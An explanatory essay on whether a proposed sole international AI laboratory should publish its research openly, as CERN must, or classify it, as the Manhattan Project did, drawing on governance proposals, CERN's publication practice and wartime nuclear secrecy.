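# Open publication or classification of research from a sole international AI laboratory

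## What is a sole international AI laboratory, and what would it have to publish or withhold?

A sole international AI laboratory is a proposed institution that several governments would run together and that alone could lawfully develop artificial intelligence above a set level. Companies, universities and individual governments would have to stop all work above that level. The laboratory's member states, the countries that fund and govern it, would give up their own advanced AI projects for a share in the common one. Supporters fear that competing companies and countries will rush to build systems that nobody can control, and they hope that one closely watched developer could go slowly.

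No sole international AI laboratory exists, so judgments about what it should do with its findings have to rely on the text of the proposals, historical precedent and how AI companies behave now. The two best-known precedents took opposite approaches. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, commits it to publishing its results. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, relied on classification, which legally restricts information to cleared people and punishes its disclosure. An AI laboratory could copy either approach or publish only some kinds of findings.

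### The main proposals

Of the proposals, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), states the monopoly most plainly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The laboratory's exclusivity would depend on a compute threshold. This is a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model on its data, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run larger than 10^24 FLOP, and in time they would also control the supply of specialised chips. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), training compute corresponds to a model's performance, with occasional surprising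 leaps, so a regulator can use it to pick out the riskiest models. The threshold becomes less effective as algorithmic efficiency (the capability gained from a given amount of training compute) improves, because a run below the threshold can then produce a system that once needed a run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the threshold over time.

Because of its focus on safety, the consortium would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023, and look for versions with the same abilities that could be proved safe. It would move on to stronger models only once it had that proof, and would stop building and wait if it could not find one.

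Hausenloy and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as their example for security, pointing out that the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Scientists at their proposed laboratory would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty, and be barred from similar AI jobs after leaving. Their work would be compartmentalised, so each person would receive only the information needed for their own task. The paper also cites CERN, but as an example of a laboratory that controls a technology because it has the only machine, and does not discuss CERN's openness.

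The MAGIC paper says research should be thoroughly vetted before anyone shares it with other researchers, even those from signatory countries. Scientific breakthroughs, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be the first outputs, would have to pass a safety check before release and would then go to all members equally. The paper does not settle who would do the vetting or what a finding would have to show to pass. It also concedes that centralising and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, since a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress.

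Miotti also founded the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, in 2024. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for twenty years. Phase 1, which includes a joint international research project called GUARD, would add international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the ban. Phase 2 would turn to the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control, including a "robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement). The plan's executive summary mentions neither GUARD nor any rule for research findings. Phase 2 does suggest some openness, because a science of measurement seems unlikely to mature if researchers cannot compare results.

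A third proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is called "Intelsat for AGI" and is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC paper, presumably because the largest training runs had grown so much since then. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI.

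This is a looser monopoly than MAGIC's. The project could license outside work above the line, and a country could stay out if it was willing to lose its AI-related trade. The draft treaty gives the project ownership of all intellectual property its work produces. It also requires a two-thirds majority for a list of "major decisions", including releasing a model's working parameters and transferring intellectual property to a private company. Publishing a training technique or a test result is not on the list, so a simple majority could apparently approve it as routine business.

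Other designs reserve only the most dangerous work for a joint facility. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, ordinary AI would need no international coordination and riskier systems would need licences. Very high-risk AI could exist only inside an international joint laboratory, and AI that threatened all of humanity would be prohibited until adequate safeguards existed. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes concentrating most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities, while individual states keep the means to shut them down if the central body abuses its position.

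"CERN for AI" usually means something different from these, a large public laboratory without a monopoly. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), compare their proposed AI Safety Project to CERN and to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, and suggest it might work with parallel efforts in industry. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution that would begin with EU and neighbouring states and a few trusted partners. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, is addressed to "bridge powers", countries caught between the United States and China. Unlike a sole laboratory, a laboratory of this kind would have competitors, and it would have to consider what they might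 do with its papers.

### What the laboratory would produce

Capability research makes AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research makes them more reliable, more controllable or easier to test for danger. Some research does both. For example, researchers might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller "black box", the part of a system whose workings nobody understands. That would improve safety, but applying the same method to the largest existing models might produce a far stronger system. A finding that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is dual-use, and the MAGIC paper, by Hausenloy and colleagues, gives this example as its reason for vetting.

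The laboratory's output would come in at least six forms, and the arguments for and against publication differ from one to the next.

Training methods are the techniques for making a model, and most capability research produces them. *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, a draft agreement that accompanies a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, defines them broadly. The definition covers the model's architecture, the selection and generation of data, the algorithms that adjust the model, ways of spreading the work over many chips, and further training after the main run. It excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as clever wording of a user's prompts.

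Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together make up the working AI system. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that nobody can contain weights after their release, because others can adapt them and strip out the safeguards. Outsiders often need the weights to check a finding, so weights belong in this discussion even though they are not findings in the ordinary sense.

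Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Its tools are mostly software, such as a program that shows which internal patterns become active when a model states something false. These tools are clearly needed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hausenloy and colleagues quote, told a US Senate committee that the internals of current models are "largely impossible to understand".

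Test results record what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. A laboratory might report that a model can find security flaws in widely used software, which both defenders and attackers would want to know.

Failure reports describe what went wrong, such as a model that got around its restrictions, a safeguard that failed, or a training run that staff had to abort. They would be especially important at a body like MAGIC, which plans to halt whenever it cannot prove safety. The member states funding the laboratory would naturally ask what it had seen to cause a halt.

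Scientific products are results that AI systems produce in other fields, such as a mathematical proof, a predicted protein structure, or a drug candidate (a compound that looks promising enough to test). Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind successors to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They note that such information is the easiest benefit to share because it costs almost nothing to pass on to one more country.

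### How a monopoly changes the question

An AI company may keep a training method secret because competitors would copy it and because dangerous people might use it. A laboratory without lawful competitors would have only the second reason. That should simplify decisions about what to publish, because any argument for secrecy would have to rest on harm that publication could cause.

The separation is less clean in the actual proposals. Forethought's project would sell access to its models and pay its investors, who may include private companies, a share of the profits. Its contractors would be firms with businesses of their own. All of them would have a financial stake in the intellectual property, and a commercial motive could easily be mistaken for a security one when the laboratory decides what to release. Forethought also wants very strong security so that states outside the project cannot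 steal model weights and build more advanced systems unsafely, and the same worry could extend to training methods. A MAGIC that every major power had joined would face much less of this risk, though it would still need to guard against criminals and members who cheat.

The security reason for withholding research also changes. A company that publishes a more efficient way to train models helps its competitors, whereas a sole laboratory that does so may help someone build, below the compute threshold, the kind of system the threshold is meant to prevent.

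At present, AI companies' statements about their own models get at least some independent scrutiny. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a recent case. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British government's AI testing institute was the only non-American government organisation given access for safety testing. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute when he was prime minister, said that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

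Member states could keep testers of this kind and send them into a sole laboratory, but testers examine only what the developer makes available, for as long as it allows. A rival with a comparable system can repeat an experiment on its own model to see whether the result holds. Under MAGIC's moratorium, repeating an experiment that needs a training run above the threshold would be illegal.

Outsiders could check some of the listed findings more easily than others. A mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and a hospital can run a trial on a drug candidate in the usual way. Public safety depends most on findings such as whether a certain method keeps a very large model under control, and these would be the hardest to check because only the laboratory would have such a model to test the method on.

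Hausenloy and colleagues make proposals that would partly address this problem, though they do not present them as answers to it. They suggest replacing a single site with a small network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. These laboratories could repeat each other's work, though security would be somewhat weaker. They also suggest a "compute bank" that would lend computing power to researchers elsewhere and monitor how they use it, alongside outside safety research on interpretability and on formal proofs of a system's limits. However, they expect that countries would still have strong reasons to join even without access to the consortium's internal research. A government that joined without that access would have given up its own advanced AI and would be relying on the laboratory's word about the only advanced AI left.

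### Where the idea stands in late 2026

As of October 2026 nobody has built a laboratory of this kind, and the political conditions for one look poor. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China as possible joint champions but explicitly set aside the question of feasibility. Later writers have mostly dropped the idea of a US–China partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a project led by the United States with its allies, and against a joint US–China project as neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would refuse.

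American policy has meanwhile favoured competition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a national project would aim to win the race that a sole international laboratory is supposed to end. The paper also quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the authors' view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for an agreement, though they argue for co-operation on safety in general terms.

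Some of the people who developed the idea have also moved on from it. Forethought says most of its work on an international project belongs to a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue. ControlAI now campaigns for a prohibition of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until governments have proper safeguards in place.

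Europe's loss of access to an American AI model has become a new argument there for joint development. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which provides access to a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Europe then lost that access. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) argues that Europe therefore needs a multinational partnership. This would be a partnership for countries that now depend on American companies, not a worldwide monopoly. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has a more modest aim. With the French AI safety centre CeSIA, it is trying to get public and philanthropic funders to direct their existing research money towards the questions that policymakers most need answered.

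## How does CERN's rule of open publication work, and would it suit an AI laboratory?

CERN's treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), requires it to publish its research. European governments opened the original treaty for signature in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Article II limits CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It also says that CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available".

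The article has no exceptions and no procedure for granting them. CERN's governing Council, where each member state has one vote, decides most matters by simple majority, but every member must accept an amendment to the convention in writing. A majority that wanted to withhold an awkward result could not change the rule by itself. Staff also may not take instructions from any government. Forethought's draft treaty appears to have no such protection.

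CERN must publish its results, but its member states may keep their own research secret. Under Article III, members are asked to help exchange scientific information, but no state has to disclose anything if it thinks doing so would harm its security. Britain and France could therefore belong to CERN while developing nuclear weapons at home. Members of a sole AI laboratory could not do sensitive research at home, so it would take place inside the laboratory or not at all.

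### How CERN publishes

Most CERN results come out as preprints, papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. Particle physicists used to mail each other paper copies, but since 1991 they have used the online repository arXiv. Since 2014 CERN has also required its authors to publish where anyone can read the work for free. SCOAP3, a consortium that CERN hosts, pays the main particle-physics journals so that neither authors nor readers have to.

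Data come out more slowly. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is CERN's main machine, a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide. In December 2020 its four main experiments agreed to release research-quality data about five years after recording them, and to aim for a complete release by the time each experiment closes. As a rule they do not release the raw detector signals, which outsiders could hardly use without the experiment's software and its team's knowledge of the equipment. Outsiders do use the released data. CMS, one of the four experiments, made its first release in November 2014, and in 2017 a group of theorists around Jesse Thaler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, none of them CMS members, published a study based on it.

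Before publication, each large team reviews a result internally, and its members are not supposed to discuss it outside until the team has approved it. In April 2011 somebody posted an internal note from ATLAS, one of the four large experiments, on a physics blog. In the note, a few members claimed a sign of the long-sought Higgs boson. ATLAS had not approved the claim, and its reviewed analysis a few weeks later found no such signal. This confidentiality is easy to reconcile with Article II because it is temporary and the team publishes whether or not the result is exciting.

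CERN similarly delays the disclosure of inventions. Under its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property* (2020), staff should report a technology with commercial promise to in-house experts and keep it private until those experts decide how to protect it. CERN must tell the inventor within four weeks whether it will seek a patent. In the meantime, non-disclosure agreements cover any discussion with outsiders, since a public description would destroy the novelty that a patent requires. When CERN does research under contract for a company, it keeps the right to publish the scientific results after a "reasonable delay". When spreading a technology conflicts with earning revenue from it, CERN gives priority to spreading it, although its definition of spreading includes commercial use.

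The policy also rules out knowledge transfer for military applications. CERN defines knowledge transfer as deliberately passing something on under a written agreement, so an arms manufacturer can learn from a published paper on superconducting magnets without breaking the rule. CERN can tolerate this because its papers contain little that would help anyone make a weapon. An AI laboratory would worry chiefly about readers it had never heard of, and a ban on deliberate transfers would not stop them from using its papers.

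### Checking results from a machine nobody else has

No other collider reaches the LHC's energies, and under its convention CERN should avoid duplicating research that its members' own laboratories are doing. CERN checks its results by running more than one experiment on the same machine. Two of these, ATLAS and CMS, sit on opposite sides of the ring and use detectors that their teams built to different designs. Each team has about 3,000 scientists, most of them employed by universities elsewhere.

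On 4 July 2012 both teams reported a new particle. CMS put its mass at 125.3 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and ATLAS at 126.5, roughly 130 times the mass of a proton. CMS had evidence of 4.9 sigma and ATLAS 5.0. Physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery. If there were no new particle, chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Later measurements confirmed that the particle behaved like the Higgs boson. In 2015 the teams combined their data to get a mass of 125.09 GeV, in a paper with more than 5,000 authors.

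The agreement was persuasive because neither team could rely on the other's work. Each had analysed its own collisions with its own methods, and the CMS analysts had fixed their selection rules before they looked at the part of the new data where a signal would appear. The teams were not fully independent, since they used the same beams and some of the same simulation software. Teams at the Tevatron, an older American collider, provided a partial outside check when they announced weaker evidence for the same particle two days earlier.

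A case from the previous year shows how the system deals with a mistake. OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos from a beam that CERN fired at it from 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are almost massless particles that pass easily through rock. On 23 September 2011 the OPERA team announced that its neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. The measurement rested on more than 15,000 neutrino events and had a significance of six sigma. After months of looking for an error, the team published the anomaly without proposing an explanation and asked other physicists to examine it.

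Within about a week, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector under the same mountain, looked for that loss in neutrinos from the same beam and did not find it. OPERA repeated its measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN and again found the neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early. This removed one possible source of error, but the team was still using the same clock.

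In February 2012 OPERA disclosed that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal to that clock had not been properly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A smaller fault in an oscillator had partly offset the effect. In March ICARUS published its own timing of seven neutrinos, which had travelled at the speed of light within the margin of error. By June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had timed neutrinos from a new run of the beam and reached the same result. OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator had by then resigned after a divided vote of no confidence.

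OPERA's own team found the bad cable, but publication brought in theorists and rival detectors, which made it very hard for the team to drop the matter. The resignations are a reason to make the rule binding. The head of a sole AI laboratory, whose funders could not get advanced AI elsewhere, would have strong motives to withhold an embarrassing anomaly, and a treaty duty to publish would make that harder.

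An AI laboratory could copy the two-team arrangement fairly cheaply for some of its findings. Separate teams could test the same trained model, as ATLAS and CMS measure the same kind of collision, and see whether both find that a safeguard holds. Checking a claim about how to train a model would require a second training run, which might cost as much as the first. Each team would also need its own testing software, or a single bug could cause errors in both teams' results, as a clock fault did twice at OPERA.

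The comparison with CERN is weaker on the question of harm. Publishing an unexplained neutrino measurement endangers nobody, but a way around a model's safeguards might be useful to an attacker on the day it was published, long before anyone understood it.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

CERN's founders could promise to publish everything because they had been careful about what CERN would study. The blogger Seifert gives the main credit for this to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, but his account deserves some caution because he labels it "~propaganda" and bases it on about twenty hours of research. In Seifert's account, Enrico Fermi offered Amaldi a professorship in Chicago in 1946. Amaldi refused it because the secrecy around Fermi's work shocked him, and he became convinced that real science had to happen without military involvement.

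Seifert also argues that the United States supported the plan partly because a large laboratory without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. That motive is hard to verify, but the convention is consistent with it. Article II lists particle accelerators with their equipment and buildings, cosmic-ray work and theory, but not reactors. Nuclear physics was at least as much a strategic asset in 1953 as AI is now. CERN's founders took the part of it that had no obvious military use and left the rest to national governments, so CERN has seldom had to decide whether a finding was too dangerous to publish.

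A sole AI laboratory would exist to do the dangerous part of the research. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sees a related "serious disanalogy" with CERN. He accepts that the economics are alike, since particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and the largest AI training runs are doing the same. But CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station are mainly scientific projects with little dual-use significance, so hostile states can share them and make decisions on scientific grounds. Frontier AI is "arguably a vital strategic asset", and the risk of espionage and model theft is very high.

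Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model. The United States leads it, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and allies join in one of three tiers. The tier depends on how much a country pays, and determines how much technology the country receives, which subcontracts it can bid for and how early it gets its aircraft. He adds that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. If an AI laboratory followed this model, governments would receive knowledge according to their contributions, and the public would have no particular claim to it.

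Supporters of the CERN model mostly propose something narrower than a sole laboratory. In an essay from around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Chatham House, the London policy institute, called a CERN for AI "one credible possible model" for some kinds of safety research. The body it describes would study AI safety and need not build powerful systems of its own. It would produce public goods that profit-seeking companies may not supply enough of, such as benchmarks for a model's robustness, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful bias.

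A body like that could probably follow Article II because, like CERN's founders, it has chosen the less dangerous part of the subject. But it would depend on companies for access to the most capable models. Chatham House points out that even when companies publish what they learn, others can act on it only after a delay. It also reports the worry that handing over copies of models for evaluation could help them spread before anyone had tested them properly, though interpretability research may not need the latest models. A sole laboratory would own the strongest models and so would not depend on companies for access, but it would face the full dual-use problem.

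Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, answers Belfield more directly in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to merge their leading AI work into one civilian project, ideally led by the United States and eventually open to every country, including China. He takes theft as seriously as Belfield does and would build highly secure chips and data centres before the partners pooled their advances. He mainly argues that the project can be secure without keeping everything secret. Model weights have to stay secret, but hiding the whole project would deprive it of outside criticism, and other countries might see the secrecy as an attempt to race ahead.

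Brundage would also keep some research secret. He suggests dividing up the laboratory's algorithmic secrets, meaning what it knows about training models and running them efficiently, so that one leaker could give away only part of them. He describes the project as a "sponge" that would absorb ideas from around the world and let only some of them out. He admits that this might be "a bridge too far" if it made outsiders unable to trust the project. But he would publish scientific breakthroughs along the way and let outside researchers study the strongest models on site or through specially designed remote access.

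Brundage keeps CERN's joint funding, civilian purpose and shared control, but he drops the unconditional duty to publish and says he may stop using the name. He and Belfield disagree mainly about whether good security makes it possible to work with rivals. If weights and the most sensitive methods could be kept safe while Chinese and American scientists worked in the same project, much of the rest could be open. Otherwise, the project would shrink to a group of allies and would probably publish less. Nobody has tested this, because no AI developer has yet shown that it can protect its weights from a determined state.

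I expect that a laboratory building the strongest AI systems under a literal copy of Article II of the CERN Convention would either have to publish training methods that other people could misuse or quietly break the rule within a year or two. The Centre for Future Generations faces the same difficulty in its blueprint for a European "CERN for AI", which gives priority to general-purpose AI. An AI laboratory could more easily adopt CERN's default of publishing, its short, fixed delays, and its requirement that every member agree before the default can change.

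### Secrecy and exclusion at CERN

In a footnote on staff vetting in the MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues write that "CERN scientists working with classified information require SECRET-level clearance", which suggests that CERN combines open publication with state secrets. They give no source. CERN's convention has no category of classified information, and the secrecy in its intellectual property policy is commercial and enforced through non-disclosure agreements. The footnote is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can run open and classified programmes side by side.

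CERN publishes its research openly, but it limits whom it works with. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2023 it decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, which expired during 2024. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, describe this as a break with CERN's past, because CERN had not excluded a country's scientists in this way even during the Cold War. The one earlier case, Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, followed a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council. CERN did keep working, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because it is also an international organisation.

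Altmann and colleagues oppose the decision. They argue that CERN lost expertise and equipment, that some of the excluded scientists may now turn to military research, and that many would refuse to come back. Their paper is advocacy and gives little weight to the case for sanctions, but its account of what happened is useful here.

The dispute also affected publication. For much of 2022 the LHC teams posted preprints but held back journal papers because they could not agree on how to list Russian institutes among the authors. Article II remained in force, and a physicist in Moscow can still read every paper, but Russian institutes lost their part in producing the results and their early access to the data. A country shut out of a sole AI laboratory would lose much more, because it could not legally do the work at home, and open papers would be poor compensation if the important ones were missing.

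### The agreement with Mistral

CERN is about to apply its practices to an AI model of its own. On 15 October 2026 it announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop a "Large Physics Model". The partners will train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. It should do several jobs that separate programs do today, such as reconstructing collisions, identifying particles and flagging unexpected signals. Marchandon reports for Reuters that the model is called Flare and that Mistral gets access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. The partners disclosed no timeline or budget.

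CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said its work with Mistral would produce AI capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". CERN's announcement of a May 2025 talk, *Large Physics Models and EuCAIF* (2025), had already described large physics models as tools "owned and developed by the scientific community". Mistral releases many of its models with open weights, so a full release would suit both partners.

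The announcement leaves open whether "shared" means publishing the weights, and under what licence. Article II covers the results of CERN's "experimental and theoretical work", but it was written in 1953, when there was no reason to ask whether a trained model was a result, a tool or an invention. CERN has to make a result generally available, whereas its intellectual property policy allows a period of confidentiality for a technology while experts decide how to protect it. The distinction matters little for a model that recognises particle tracks, but a sole AI laboratory with the same wording in its treaty would face the question with its first large model.

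## What did secrecy in the Manhattan Project achieve, and what did it cost?

CERN's founders avoided most decisions about dangerous findings by leaving reactors and weapons to national governments. American physicists had faced those decisions more than a decade earlier. They began to withhold results in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project existed, without any government order.

### The physicists censor themselves

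Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. When news of uranium fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) reached New York early in 1939, he tried to organise a pact of silence. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to keep the credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart pieced this story together from letters and interviews.

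Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed withholding fission results, though he later agreed to accept a majority decision. Senior British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The team believed that only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group backed the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, the paper set off official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

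Szilard had more success in 1940, with Europe at war. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator that a natural uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element. That element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

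Two Berkeley physicists who had missed the connection with bombs published the first step of Turner's process that June. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that read fission papers before journals printed them. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected the papers to be printed eventually, with their original dates. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details stayed out of print until after the war.

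### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, blamed Bothe's experiment. By this account, Fermi's paper would have shown the Germans their mistake.

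Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute the link in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, after going back to the German reports. Physicists on both sides calculated graphite's neutron absorption from how far neutrons travelled through it and from carbon's tendency to scatter them. Both sides used a scattering figure about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high.

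Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for his graphite (a millibarn is a unit for the chance that an atom captures a neutron). He then burned some graphite to estimate how much of this came from impurities left in the ash. He attributed 1.7 millibarns to them, leaving about 7.5 for pure carbon. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, and Bothe's margin of error was 1. The true figure for carbon is about 3.2. Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and partly escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so it did not show up in the ash. Fermi's group faced the same puzzle with its own ash that month.

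Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron without Fermi's help and reported it in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was very scarce because steelmakers needed it. The Americans were luckier, since a company in Pennsylvania had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and the project could claim the highest wartime priority for making graphite from it. Fermi's secret 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns was almost right, but partly by accident. Park and colleagues attribute its accuracy to errors in his method, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

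Popular histories still tend to accept the story of Bothe's mistake, while Park and colleagues, and the historian Mark Walker before them, are much more doubtful. Publishing Fermi's figure in the spring of 1940 might still have led German physicists to look for boron a year earlier, because it matched a prediction Heisenberg had already made. But they would still have needed clean graphite, and Siemens, their supplier, had lost its American petroleum coke that January. Without the secrecy, Germany would probably have had more confidence in graphite but still no working reactor.

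The lack of publications also hinted at secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and no American responded. Flerov later noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Compartmentalisation

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, extended secrecy from journals to the project's own staff. He compartmentalised their work, and according to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

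Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, wanted his scientists to talk to one another. In a June 1943 memorandum on sharing information, which the historian Wellerstein has put online in *Documents from Restricted Data*, he sought a middle way between free exchange and Groves's rules. Groves complained that people discussed too much of the overall project at the laboratory's weekly colloquium, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites and of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed this information.

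Szilard thought these rules had nearly kept the country from getting the bomb. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a meeting with the government's head of wartime research, describes a failure at Columbia. He and Fermi worked on fission there, while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. From the autumn of 1940 the rules kept the two groups from talking freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but neither group saw that separated uranium would make a bomb small enough to use. The British government pointed this out in mid-1941. Szilard wrote that its physicists had been free to discuss the two subjects together.

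In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. He was not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes Groves as regarding him as troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst. In his notes, Szilard blames secrecy along with slow purchasing, thin funding and the power of the contractor DuPont. He also gives the new reactors and one of the uranium plants little better than even odds of working, and both worked. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, presents the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components, and freer discussion could have saved only limited time because the huge factories took so long to build. The example of the small bomb is more convincing than the estimate of 18 months, though some of the fault there lay with Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee and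 reportedly left the British findings in his safe.

The best-known example of secrecy endangering workers in the Manhattan Project comes from Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos and described it in a talk decades later. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were separating uranium-235 without knowing the physics behind the hazard. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so far less uranium can start a chain reaction in a solution. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw how the workers handled the solutions and raised the alarm. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the material behaved. The army agreed, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman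 was a storyteller and may have embellished the details, but workers who know a safety rule without the reason for it cannot tell when it no longer protects them.

### A secret from whom?

Hausenloy and colleagues say the Manhattan Project maintained secrecy from 1942 to 1946 while employing 130,000 workers. They conclude that secret information can stay secret with enough motivation and resources.

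The Manhattan Project kept its secret well from the American public and, as far as anyone knows, from Germany and Japan, until President Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day it was dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the workers could not have given the secret away, since nobody had told them what they were making. An official account of the project appeared within a week of the announcement.

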